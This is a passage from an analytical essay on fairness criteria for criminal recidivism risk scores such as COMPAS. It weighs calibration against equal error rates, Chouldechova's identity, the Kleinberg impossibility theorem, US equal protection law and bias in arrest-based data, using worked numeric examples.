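|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 20 percent | 50 | 80 |
| Of these, would reoffend | 10 | 16 |
| People with a score of 60 percent | 50 | 20 |
| Of these, would reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

The false positive rate is three times as high in group A, even though the court treats everyone with the same risk alike. Half of group A scores 60 percent, compared with a fifth of group B, so the court detains a larger share of group A, including a larger share of those who would not have reoffended. This can happen even if the court does not know who belongs to which group. In a version of Long's caving trip, the organisers guess people's height from their stride length. They use no information about sex, but they turn away a larger share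 of the men who are short enough for the trip than of the women who are short enough.

The group with the higher base rate tends to have the higher false positive rate, but this is not always so, although Long says it must be. Suppose half of the first group has a 90 percent risk and half of the second has a 60 percent risk, while everyone else in both groups has a 10 percent risk. The base rates are 50 percent in the first group and 35 percent in the second. If a court detains everyone with a risk above 50 percent, the false positive rate is 10 percent in the first group and 31 percent in the second, because people with a 90 percent risk are seldom false positives.

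The police can also change a group's error rates without any change in how the court makes decisions. Hellman asks what would happen if they arrested the first 100 people they met on the street. Suppose they arrest 100 more members of group A for trivial offences, all with a risk score of 20 percent. The court releases them, and 80 do not reoffend. Group A's false positive rate falls from 33 percent (20 of 60) to 14 percent (20 of 140), although the same 20 people are still jailed needlessly and 100 more have been arrested.

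Chouldechova offers a rough guide to how much of the COMPAS gap has this cause. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge lowered that ratio to 1.72. The gap also remained among people with few or no prior offences. Differences in those four factors therefore account for part of the gap. The rest may come from other answers on the questionnaire, and a supporter of equal error rates can fairly ask what those answers measure.

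### Unequal errors as a warning

Hellman accepts that error rates depend on a group's make-up but still thinks the ratio between them matters, because it can reflect how bad we think each mistake is. The English jurist Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Airport security, by contrast, searches many harmless travellers because missing a terrorist would be much worse. A country that applied Blackstone's ratio to white defendants and a less generous one to Black defendants would be discriminating, and the COMPAS figures look as though Broward County was doing that.

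Hellman then explains why this appearance is misleading. Blackstone's ratio applies to people against whom the evidence is equally strong, whereas error rates combine people with strong and weak evidence against them. A difference in the ratio therefore suggests unfairness but is not itself unfair. She thinks it gives officials a reason to spend money on checking their data and to ask where the difference in base rates came from. If people abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that holds this against them may be predicting correctly, but it is making them suffer again for a wrong someone else did to them, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. The worry is most serious for racial groups with a history of mistreatment.

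Most of this argument depends on base rates and their history, which officials could investigate without calculating an error ratio. Hellman answers that the errors show how differences in base rates affect people, which makes those differences matter more. That seems a good reason to investigate more closely, but it gives no reason to aim for equal ratios.

Babic and Johnson King (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, reach a similar position for different reasons. They hold that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people in one group relative to people in another, not on the outcomes for each group. They draw on economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination by employers and philosopher P. F. Strawson's idea that resentment is a response to a lack of goodwill. A judge who minds needless detention less when the defendant is Black will detain Black defendants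 at a lower level of risk, which raises their false positives and lowers their false negatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King therefore treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

A difference between groups in the ratio of false positive to false negative rates is only prima facie evidence that a court cares about them unequally. In the two-score county, the false positive rate is 1.3 times the false negative rate in group A and 0.2 times in group B, even though the court cares equally about everyone. A better test of equal care would be whether the court detains people from both groups at the same level of risk. Like Babic and Johnson King, Long looks at how heavily a decision-maker weighs each mistake.

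Hellman also considers whose burdens to count. The legal scholar Aziz Huq would weigh a tool's harms and benefits for a minority group as a whole, including the people it protects from crime. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that wrongly gives low grades to many well-prepared men. Less able men who never took the exam might benefit, because they would face less competition for jobs, but this would not make it fair to those who did. Her reply works for judging how a tool treats the people it scores. But Huq is asking whether the tool should exist, and the benefits to others matter to that decision.

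### People who cannot show that they are low risk

The philosopher Grant gives a reason to care about error rates that is harder for Long to answer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Someone from a poor neighbourhood who would never reoffend may have no way to show that she differs from neighbours who would. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness.

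Suppose a tool classifies people without a steady job as high risk. Each of two groups has 100 defendants who would not reoffend if released, and 80 of them have a steady job in the richer group, compared with 40 in the poorer group. The false positive rate is therefore 20 percent in the richer group and 60 percent in the poorer group. A woman from the poorer group who has no job and would not reoffend can reasonably think that she would probably have had a job and a low score if she had grown up in the richer group. Filbert could not reasonably think the same about his section, because it had no effect on his paper. So the first step in Long's argument fails when belonging to a group affects the evidence about its members.

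*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) deals with the same kind of case. It starts from equal protection, here a moral principle about how to share out the risk of mistakes, and finds that this principle avoids many of the counterexamples to equal error rates. But the principle conflicts with moral intuition in some common situations, for instance when the predictor is an effect of the protected characteristic, as a job record might be an effect of race. The paper proposes a revised principle that uses causes to judge whether people bear a fair share of the risk.

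Long could reply, as Hedden does, that the injustice lies in who gets jobs and not in the prediction. The woman's complaint would still stand, since the court is the one detaining her, but that doesn't mean the court should equalise error rates. Better evidence is a more direct remedy, because if the court could learn something else about her that distinguishes her from riskier neighbours, it could release her without changing its standard for anyone.

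Grant's complaint also suggests counting errors by people's true risk rather than by whether they went on to reoffend. Detaining someone would then be a mistake only if their true risk was below the threshold. Hedden's forecaster makes no such mistakes in either room, because each coin is labeled with its true chance, so the coins are no longer a counterexample. The woman whose record overstates her risk would still count as wrongly detained. But court records show outcomes, not true risks, so an auditor could not calculate these error rates from the kind of data ProPublica used.

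### Making errors equal by making them worse

A court can meet an equality condition by improving matters for one group or by worsening them for the other. In the two-score county, the court could raise group B's false positive rate to 33 percent by detaining 20 of the 80 people in group B who score 20 percent. On average, 16 of those 20 would not have reoffended. Nobody in group A would go free as a result, and the false negative rates would still differ, at 25 and 43 percent.

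The court could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 11 percent, but it would have to release about 33 of the group's 50 high scorers, of whom about 20 would reoffend. It would still detain people in group B with the same score. Chouldechova similarly estimates that if COMPAS's high-risk label had to remain equally reliable for both races, lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level would raise their false negative rate from 28 percent to around 70 percent. She thinks it may be better in some cases to let the label's reliability differ, which a court could do by using a different threshold for each group.

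Detaining more harmless people in one group just to equalize error rates is absurd, and few supporters of equal error rates would want it. They can add the condition that no group's errors may rise, or they can ask only for improvements that do not burden others too much, as Lazar and Stone do for accuracy. Hellman would rather make tools more accurate, which reduces errors and tends to narrow the gap between groups. All these proposals are easier to defend than strict equality, but a tool could satisfy them and still have unequal error rates.

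Fairness in decisions made without algorithms gives little support to either family of criteria. In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) compares sentencing with hiring in a job market where past sexism has left men more likely than women to be qualified for certain jobs. A man and a woman may then look equally good on paper although the man is more likely to be qualified. Many people, including Lippert-Rasmussen, do not think fairness gives an employer a reason to correct for this by marking the woman down. Three plausible claims therefore cannot all be true: miscalibration is not unfair bias in hiring, it is unfair bias in sentencing, and hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.

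Lippert-Rasmussen is unsure which of the three claims to give up, but he leans towards allowing some violations of calibration when base rates differ. This weakens one objection to equal error rates, that they conflict with something fairness requires. But he does not endorse equal error rates, and suggests that perhaps neither criterion defines fairness. Employers rarely find out how rejected applicants would have done, so ordinary judgements about fair hiring probably do not depend on error rates at all.

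### Race-specific thresholds and equal protection law

When a court uses a calibrated score and a single threshold, the distribution of risk in each group determines that group's error rates. To equalise those rates without a better score or a different set of defendants, the court usually has to use a different threshold for each group. At some scores, it must then detain white defendants and release Black defendants who are just as likely to reoffend. Long points out that adjusting the scores by race and keeping one threshold has the same effect.

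US constitutional law makes this very difficult. Under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, judges examine some kinds of unequal treatment more closely than others. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of scrutiny. A government that treats people differently by race faces strict scrutiny, and must show that its rule is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. A rule that distinguishes by sex must be substantially related to an important interest, while one that distinguishes by age needs only a rational connection to a legitimate interest.

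Hellman considers a tool that labels white defendants high risk at a score of 6 or above and Black defendants high risk at 8 or above. In 2020, she regarded it as uncontroversial that such a rule would face strict scrutiny and probably fail. A remedial purpose would not exempt it, since the Supreme Court also applies strict scrutiny to racial classifications meant to remedy past discrimination.

The law is much more tolerant of the gap that such a rule would close. Nguyen and colleagues quote the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in Washington v. Davis, which held that a law is not invalid simply because it affects a greater proportion of one race than of another. Hellman adds that strict scrutiny applies only if officials chose a rule because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A county can therefore use a single threshold even if it knows that false positives will fall more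 heavily on Black defendants. On her reading, it could also pick a tool with more equal error ratios, as long as the tool did not sort people by race.

Hellman sees more room for using race earlier, when deciding which facts count as evidence. If unstable housing predicted reoffending for white defendants but not for Black defendants, a formula could include it only for white defendants. If the police arrest Black drug sellers more readily than white ones, a past drug arrest may be a weaker predictor of a Black defendant's future conduct, and a separate formula could account for this. Everyone would still face the same threshold. She argues that this is not clearly disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a trait such as race.

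Designers have reason to be cautious about relying on that. Nguyen and colleagues find a consensus against using race as an input to these tools, but no such agreement about sex. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted COMPAS's use of gender because it makes the scores more accurate, while a New Jersey statute forbids pretrial recommendations that discriminate by gender. Using race may also add nothing to accuracy, as in the Broward County model of violent reoffending.

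The legal obstacle to race-specific thresholds also affects opponents of equal error rates. Long, for example, would allow a higher threshold for Black defendants if detention harms them more. His reason is unrelated to false positive rates, but a court that followed it would still use a race-specific threshold.

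## Why the two criteria conflict, and how far the conflict can be reduced

If the law let a court set a different threshold for each race, the court could equalise its error rates, but its high-risk label would usually stop being equally reliable for both groups. This follows arithmetically from the four cells of a two-by-two table.

### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Of these, pN reoffend, and the tool gives a high-risk label to a share 1 − FNR of them. The number of correct high-risk labels is therefore

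TP = pN × (1 − FNR).

The positive predictive value fixes how many wrong labels accompany the correct ones. At 60 percent there are 40 wrong labels for every 60 correct ones, and in general

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Substituting gives the identity Chouldechova uses to explain the COMPAS figures:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

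The first factor is the odds of reoffending, which depend on the group, not the tool. If two groups have different odds, at least one of the other three rates has to differ too.

In ProPublica's data the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Imagine a tool with a positive predictive value of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent for both. Among 1,000 Black defendants, 510 would have a new arrest. The tool would correctly flag about 332 of them, and would wrongly flag 221 of the other 490, or 45 percent. Among 1,000 white defendants it would correctly flag about 254 of 390 and wrongly flag 169 of 610, or 28 percent. The designer could instead hold a different pair of rates equal, and the gap would move to the remaining one:

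| Equal in both groups | Rate that must differ | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 60%, FNR 35% | False positive rate | 45% | 28% |
| FPR 30%, FNR 35% | Positive predictive value | 69% | 58% |
| PPV 60%, FPR 30% | False negative rate | 57% | 30% |

Chouldechova calls the error gaps that ProPublica found a "direct consequence" of predictive parity and unequal base rates, but these two facts explain why there is a gap without explaining its full size. If predictive values and false negative rates were equal across groups, the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, which is the ratio of the two groups' odds of a new arrest. The actual false positive rates had a ratio of 1.9, mainly because COMPAS missed a much smaller share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest (28 percent, against 48 percent of white defendants).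 Barenstein's corrected base rates, 43 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white defendants, make the conflict slightly worse by raising the ratio of the odds to 1.8.

The identity allows one exception to the conflict. If every high-risk label a tool gives is correct, its false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. Such a tool would satisfy both criteria if it also missed the same share of reoffenders in each group, but no tool in use is nearly that accurate.

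### The theorem for scores

The identity concerns a yes-or-no label at one threshold, so one might hope that the conflict disappears if courts use the full score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that it does not. They consider three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within groups, the strict form of calibration.
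- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The second and third conditions, which Kleinberg and colleagues call balance for the negative and positive class, extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

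The proof uses the fact that strict calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of those who do not reoffend and y the average score of those who do. In a group with base rate p, it follows that

(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

This is a straight line in x and y, and its slope depends on the same odds that appear in Chouldechova's identity. The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so a single point has to lie on both groups' lines. If the base rates differ, the lines cross only at x = 0 and y = 1, where everyone who reoffends has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. If the base rates are equal, the two lines are the same line. (The informal outline in Kleinberg and colleagues' paper writes one population size for both groups. Their full proof allows different sizes, as does the compact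 version in *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022).)

The county with accurate scores of 20 and 60 percent illustrates the theorem. Its base rates are 40 percent in group A and 28 percent in group B. People who would not reoffend have an average score of 33 percent in group A and 24 percent in group B. For people who would reoffend, the averages are 50 and 37 percent.

Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. Giving everyone the base rate as a score would meet all three, though a judge would learn nothing about any particular defendant from such a score. Hedden's two rooms had equal base rates and calibrated forecasts, but the average scores still differed.

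The theorem does not strictly apply to COMPAS scores, which are ranks and not probabilities. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) covers that case. It assumes only the weaker form of calibration, but requires that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in both groups, not just the same average. If base rates differ, only a perfect predictor can meet both conditions. The general problem is older than any of these papers. Smola and Smola recount that researchers studying educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they could not all hold together.

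The same averages reveal how big the gaps must be when a score is strictly calibrated. Using a and b for the two groups, some rearranging gives

(1 − p_a)(x_a − x_b) + p_a(y_a − y_b) = (p_a − p_b) × [1 − (y_b − x_b)].

The left side is a weighted average of the two gaps in average scores. The right side is the gap in base rates, reduced according to how well the score separates reoffenders from others in group b. Suppose a calibrated score in Broward County averaged 15 points higher for white defendants with a new arrest than for white defendants without one. The base rates are 12 points apart, so the two racial gaps would average 12 × 0.85, or about 10 points. With a modestly accurate tool, the average gap in scores is therefore nearly as large as the gap in base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base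 rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

### What follows about fairness

Erman, Furendal and Möller explain in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility* that the two criteria conflict only when prediction is imperfect and base rates are unequal. Both conditions hold almost everywhere that courts use risk scores. The conflict also does not depend on how the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to human decision-makers, so a county that replaced COMPAS with judges' estimates of each defendant's risk would face the same limit, though the judges' errors would be harder to count.

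But the theorem contains no premise about fairness. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) describes the general form of such results: nothing can satisfy both A and B unless some special condition C holds. To conclude that no risk score can be fair, one must also assume that fairness requires both A and B, which the philosophers dispute. If Hedden is right that only calibration is a plausible requirement, a calibrated score with unequal error rates need not be unfair. Someone who thinks equal error rates matter more can accept the same theorem and give up calibration. Corbett-Davies and Goel regard the results as conflicts between flawed criteria rather than as a limit on how fair a tool can be. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any criterion.

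The proof takes the base rates as given. It holds whether they reflect what people did or what the police recorded, and whether or not better housing or drug treatment policy could bring them closer together. It also holds whatever a court does with a high score, so the gaps are the same size whether the score leads to jail or to a training course.

Smola and Smola draw a broader conclusion that needs more caution. They prove that if the data for two groups differ in any way, a tool can pass every test on a finite checklist of fairness criteria and still fail some further test, even when base rates are equal. But they count any comparison of group averages as a criterion. If the members of one group are two years older on average, the data fail the criterion of "equal average age", and nobody would call a risk score unfair for that reason alone. The result is a good argument against treating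 a passed checklist as proof of fairness, but it doesn't show that a tool is unjust whenever it fails a test.

### Keeping calibration and relaxing the error rates

Because the conflict arises from three conditions together, several researchers have tried to keep most of what each side wants by weakening one condition. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) keep strict calibration but require equality in only one kind of error. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they measure errors by average scores instead of by labels at a threshold.

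Suppose group A has a base rate of 40 percent, and its members who do not reoffend have an average score of 25 percent. Group B has a base rate of 30 percent, and its members who do not reoffend average 20 percent. If predictions for group A cannot be improved, the designer can equalize these averages and keep the scores calibrated only by making predictions for group B worse. To do this, the designer picks half of group B at random and replaces each of their scores with the group's base rate of 30 percent. The scores stay calibrated, and people who do not reoffend now average 25 percent in both groups. But among people who do reoffend, the average falls from 53 to 42 percent in group B and stays at 62.5 percent in group A, so the gap between the groups in this other kind of error more than doubles.

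Nobody in group A gains from this, and some people in group B, chosen at random, lose the benefit of a good record. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated method does better under their assumptions, and they expect most practitioners to object to it. Sometimes even this method cannot equalize the average scores of people who would not reoffend. In the county with scores of 20 and 60 percent, the designer could give everyone in group B the group's base rate of 28 percent, and those who would not reoffend would still have a lower average score than their counterparts in group A, who average 33 percent.

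Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, reduce the conflict further by requiring calibration of the score and equal error rates across groups for the high-risk label, with one threshold for everyone. This is possible when, in each group, the reoffending rate is at or above the threshold among people labeled high-risk and below it among people labeled low-risk.

The second row of the Broward table shows how scores can be calibrated and still give equal error rates. With a false positive rate of 30 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent in both groups, 69 percent of high-risk and 34 percent of low-risk Black defendants would have a new arrest. For white defendants, the figures would be 58 and 24 percent. If each defendant's score is the figure for their race and label, the scores are calibrated, because 69 percent of people with a score of 69 percent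 have a new arrest, and likewise for the other scores. A single threshold of 54 percent reproduces the labels, so the error rates are equal too. The theorem still holds because the scores are unequal. Among people with no new arrest, the average score is 45 percent for Black defendants and 34 percent for white defendants.

Reich and Vijaykumar applied a more refined version to the actual COMPAS scores, using that threshold of 54 percent, and report that it removed the racial gaps in error rates while preserving calibration. This is an advance on choosing one criterion and abandoning the other, but it has several drawbacks. The high-risk label is no longer equally reliable for both races, so it fails Northpointe's own test. The labels are less accurate than the best available, and the method partly randomises the scores, so two people with identical records can receive different ones. It also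 adjusts the scores separately for each racial group, which could meet much the same legal objection in a US court as race-specific thresholds, although the threshold is the same for everyone.

Whether the scheme works also depends on the threshold. A threshold of 54 percent suits a court that thinks a false positive is about 1.2 times as bad as a false negative. The lowest estimate Chouldechova cites is that a false negative is 2.6 times as bad as a false positive, which implies a threshold of 28 percent. The low-risk Black defendants in the example, whose risk is 34 percent, would then be above the threshold, and the scheme would fail at those error rates. Other rates might work, but if one error is judged much worse than the other, the only solutions left are to flag everyone or nobody. More informative data would improve predictions and so enlarge the set of error rates that both groups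 can reach.

### Comparing similar defendants

In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, the philosopher Beigang (2023) proposes leaving the score unchanged and testing both criteria on matched groups. Matching, a technique from medical and social research, pairs each member of one group with a member of the other who has similar characteristics. If the matching is perfect, the groups no longer differ in the things that predict reoffending, and the two criteria, modified in this way, no longer conflict.

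*Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility* (Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 matched pairs from the Broward data, each made up of one Black and one white defendant with the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge. With matching, the racial gap in false positive rates fell from 22 to 8 percentage points, and the gap in predictive values fell from 5 to 3. Matching therefore greatly reduced the conflict between the criteria, but the remaining gap in error rates was still in the direction ProPublica had reported.

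The matched defendants were not much like the county's defendants as a whole. About half of defendants in the full data had more than one prior conviction, compared with a fifth of those in the matched pairs, and some records appeared up to seven times. Matching also tests only whether COMPAS treats a Black and a white defendant with the same record differently. That is worth knowing, but ProPublica's complaint was about the burden on all Black defendants who were not arrested again. If policing gave some of them longer records than white people who behaved in the same way, matching on those records would hide the disparity that a critic wants to examine.

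### Tolerances instead of exact equality

Few people would insist on exact equality if the gap were only one or two points. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose that designers weight each kind of error by its harm and minimise the total, while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small distance of each other. The tolerance makes a solution easier to find, and the weights require designers to state how bad each kind of error is. But the rule doesn't limit the gap in false positive rates. The first row of the Broward table would pass because its false negative rates are identical, even though its false positive rates differ by 17 points.

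In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022) adjust a model's output to come as close as possible to meeting three criteria together, accepting some violation of each. The criteria are equal error rates, equal predictive values and equal shares of each group receiving the label. In their experiments, the method improved all three with little loss of performance. Chouldechova notes that the third criterion is hard to justify for reoffending, but the approach does not depend on it.

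Accepting small differences between groups can greatly reduce the conflict. At the Broward base rates, if the predictive value is 63 percent for Black defendants and 57 percent for white defendants, and the false negative rates are 38 and 32 percent, Chouldechova's identity gives false positive rates of 38 and 33 percent. No gap is larger than 6 points, whereas the false positive rates differed by 17 points when the other two rates had to match exactly. A county that could accept gaps of that size would face only a modest conflict, provided its tool was accurate enough to reach these rates. If it started from COMPAS's actual error rates, however, it would need race-specific thresholds or scores to reach them.

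### Conflicting verdicts on real data

*Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (Joshi, 2025) shows how the conflict looks to someone auditing a model. Joshi trained four models on data from the US National Institute of Justice and tested each against a long list of criteria. (The text gives the dataset size as 250,000, but the tables add up to about 25,750 people.) The most accurate model, which used gradient boosting, was right 74 percent of the time and was the only one to pass the test for calibration by race.

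The same model failed the tests for equal error rates. Joshi treats not reoffending as the "positive" outcome, so the paper's false positives are what this debate usually calls false negatives, and vice versa. In the usual terms, the false positive rate was 5.4 points higher for Black people and the false negative rate was 2.2 points higher for white people. But a low-risk label was correct 1.2 points more often for white people, which Joshi counts as unfair to them because they apparently had to be slightly safer to get it. Depending on the test, then, the same model was unbiased, biased against Black people, or biased against white people. The sizes of these gaps are more informative than their statistical significance, because the significance tests treat 250 models as independent even though their training data was almost identical.

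Stricter definitions could stop different tests from leading to different conclusions, as Joshi hopes, only if auditors agreed to drop some of the tests. Making each definition more exact does not remove the conflict between the definitions.

An audit of group error rates can also miss large differences in how the choice of model affects individuals. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to inform decisions on parole and sentence conditions. From the records of about 17,500 releases, they built 78 simple scoring models with nearly the same accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. Two models picked at random gave the same result for 91 percent of the people released in 2019, but for roughly 30 percent of those people, at least one of the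 78 models gave a different result from the others. Most of these people had scores close to the threshold, so their results could depend on which of several equally good models the authorities adopted.

Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces. Compared with a single model of the same type, this cut the false positive rate from 43 to 28 percent but raised the false negative rate from 17 to 31 percent. The largest gap between any two groups, defined by age, sex and nationality, was half a percentage point for false positives and 6 points for false negatives. Chouldechova's identity still applies when the gaps are this small. Across all the releases, 50 percent of prisoners under 30 returned to prison, compared with 36 percent of older ones. At those base rates, if both age groups had a false positive rate of 28 percent and a false negative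 rate of 31 percent, 71 percent of the younger prisoners labeled high-risk would return to prison, compared with 58 percent of the older ones.

The case for using the lowest score relies on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. This principle suits parole decisions, where a high score can keep someone in prison. It is less suitable when staff use RisCanvi to plan rehabilitation, because a prisoner whose score is too low may miss out on help.

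## Rearrest as a measure of reoffending

Calibration and equal error rates conflict only when base rates differ, and every base rate in the COMPAS dispute is calculated from arrests. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but no complete record of reoffending exists. Designers therefore train most risk scores on new arrests, and auditors such as ProPublica check the scores against the same kind of record. Arrest records omit the many crimes that victims never report and the reported crimes that police don't solve, and they include some people who were wrongly arrested. Statisticians call the recorded outcome a label, and label bias occurs when the label misrepresents one group's behavior more than another's.

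### How policing changes a base rate

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people reoffend at the same rate, 48 percent. The police arrest 60 percent of the reoffenders in group A, where they patrol more, and 40 percent of those in group B. The recorded base rates are then 29 and 19 percent. A designer trains a score on these arrests, and it takes two values, 12 and 36 percent:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
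| People with a score of 12 percent | 300 | 700 |
| Of these, had a new arrest | 36 (12%) | 84 (12%) |
| Of these, reoffended | 60 (20%) | 210 (30%) |
| People with a score of 36 percent | 700 | 300 |
| Of these, had a new arrest | 252 (36%) | 108 (36%) |
| Of these, reoffended | 420 (60%) | 270 (90%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated to rearrest but badly miscalibrated to reoffending. A court that detained everyone with the higher score would hold people from group A at a much lower risk of reoffending than people from group B, which calibration is supposed to prevent. It would detain 54 percent of the people in group A who would not reoffend (280 of 520), compared with 6 percent in group B (30 of 520). An auditor using rearrest data would calculate these false positive rates as 63 and 24 percent, greatly understating the ratio between them. The auditor's false negative rates would be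 correct, but only because the police in this example catch the same share of reoffenders at every score within each group.

If we ignore wrongful arrests, a group's recorded base rate is its true rate multiplied by the chance that a reoffender is caught. The corrected base rates in Broward County are 43 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white ones. Policing alone could produce that gap if the police caught Black reoffenders about 1.4 times as often as white reoffenders. Whether they do seems to depend on the crime.

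### Drug offences and violent offences

A ratio of 1.4 looks low for drug crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite estimates that Black people are 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but account for 29 percent of drug arrests. That is about 2.9 times as many arrests per Black user as per non-Black user. The comparison is rough because the arrests include those for selling drugs, not only for using them. But the police find most drug offences by looking for them, so where they look strongly affects whom they arrest.

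Violent crimes usually come to light because someone reports them, and the police have less discretion about whether to make an arrest. The racial mix of people arrested for violence also roughly matches the mix that victims describe in national surveys. Some researchers have therefore treated violent arrests as a nearly unbiased measure of violent offending. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this with crime reports that police in 16 states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They used about 3.5 million incidents with one victim and one offender, both listed as Black or white, and calculated how often the police made an arrest:

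| | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Black offenders are less likely than white offenders to be arrested for robbery and assault, the reverse of the pattern for drug offenses. Much of this difference comes from geography. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Within each area, arrest rates were similar for Black and white offenders. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by white offenders, which helps to explain the statewide gap of 20 percentage points in arrest rates.

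Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations. The police may put less effort into less serious violence when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The researchers cannot tell from the crime reports which is right. They also cannot derive a single correction for race, because after they adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the size and even the direction of the racial gap in arrests depended on which incidents they included. White offenders were typically more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but this gap shrank or reversed when the victim was Black.

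A tool trained on rearrests across Tennessee would tend to underestimate the risk of people in Memphis, most of them Black. Lowering Black defendants' scores on the assumption that arrests always exaggerate Black offending would make that error worse. A rearrest score can also make someone likely to commit rape look safer than someone equally likely to commit aggravated assault, because rape leads to an arrest less than half as often.

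These figures cover only crimes known to the police, and victims reported about two in five violent crimes in 2019. Reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black. Since the victim and offender are of the same race in most violent crimes, this may offset part of the gap in arrests. Some police agencies may also leave out incidents that did not end in an arrest. The evidence is still good enough to reject the assumption that the drug figures can stand in for crime in general. The main COMPAS recidivism score covers any new misdemeanour or felony, so its base rates mix offences whose arrest records may be skewed in opposite directions.

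### Other faults in the record

In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues criticise computer scientists for treating the Broward data as the truth about each defendant. One problem is that courts only learn the outcomes for people they release. If judges released only the safest-looking Black defendants but most white ones, the Black defendants with recorded outcomes would be an unusually low-risk group. Another is that ProPublica's two years of follow-up include arrests made after a defendant's case had closed, which have little to do with whether the person was safe to release before trial.

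Scores that predict missed court dates have a similar weakness. Developers often say these scores measure flight risk, but Bao and colleagues cite surveys in which people missed hearings because of work, scheduling or transport. Those difficulties are more common among poorer defendants, and a text reminder or bus fare may solve them.

Barenstein found a simpler error in ProPublica's data. ProPublica wrongly kept 998 late-scored people, who made up 31 percent of everyone in the file with a new arrest within two years and raised the rearrest rate at every COMPAS score. Anyone can correct this error by dropping them, because the file includes the screening dates, but researchers can't make a similar correction for crimes that were never recorded.

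### Mayson on prediction and the past

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson argues that giving up risk scores, as many critics of biased arrest data ask courts to do, would not help because the problem lies in prediction itself. All prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past unless somebody intervenes. If the records show an event happening more often to Black people, an accurate forecast will predict it more often for them. A judge who relies on experience makes the same kind of forecast from fewer cases and vaguer memories.

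The argument also counts against adjusting the scores. Mayson agrees that arrests probably misrepresent racial differences in offending. But she argues that unless we know the true offending rates, a designer who changes the predictions to fit a preferred estimate is replacing one unverified estimate with another. The evidence on drugs and assault supports her, since the two would need corrections in opposite directions. Leaving out facts that correlate with race doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes the gap only by making the tool less accurate.

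She proposes that courts be stricter about what they predict. If the risk that matters is serious crime, and no data fairly represent it, then officials have no basis for predicting it and should not use the prediction to justify detention. They also should not predict "any arrest" instead just because it is easier to count.

Mayson argues persuasively that judges also rely on the past when they predict behavior intuitively. Her claim that there is "every reason to expect" the same amount of racial inequality from judges as from risk tools is less persuasive, because it is empirical. One of her own recollections, quoted by Bao and colleagues, suggests how the amounts could differ. As a public defender in New Orleans, she took three past arrests to mean little more than that a Black client had lived in the city, where the police constantly arrested Black men over trivial things, but she saw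 the same record as a bad sign in a white client. A formula that does not use race cannot discount a record in this way. Someone who knows how the local police work can, though it is unclear whether many judges do.

### Does equalising predictions correct the bias?

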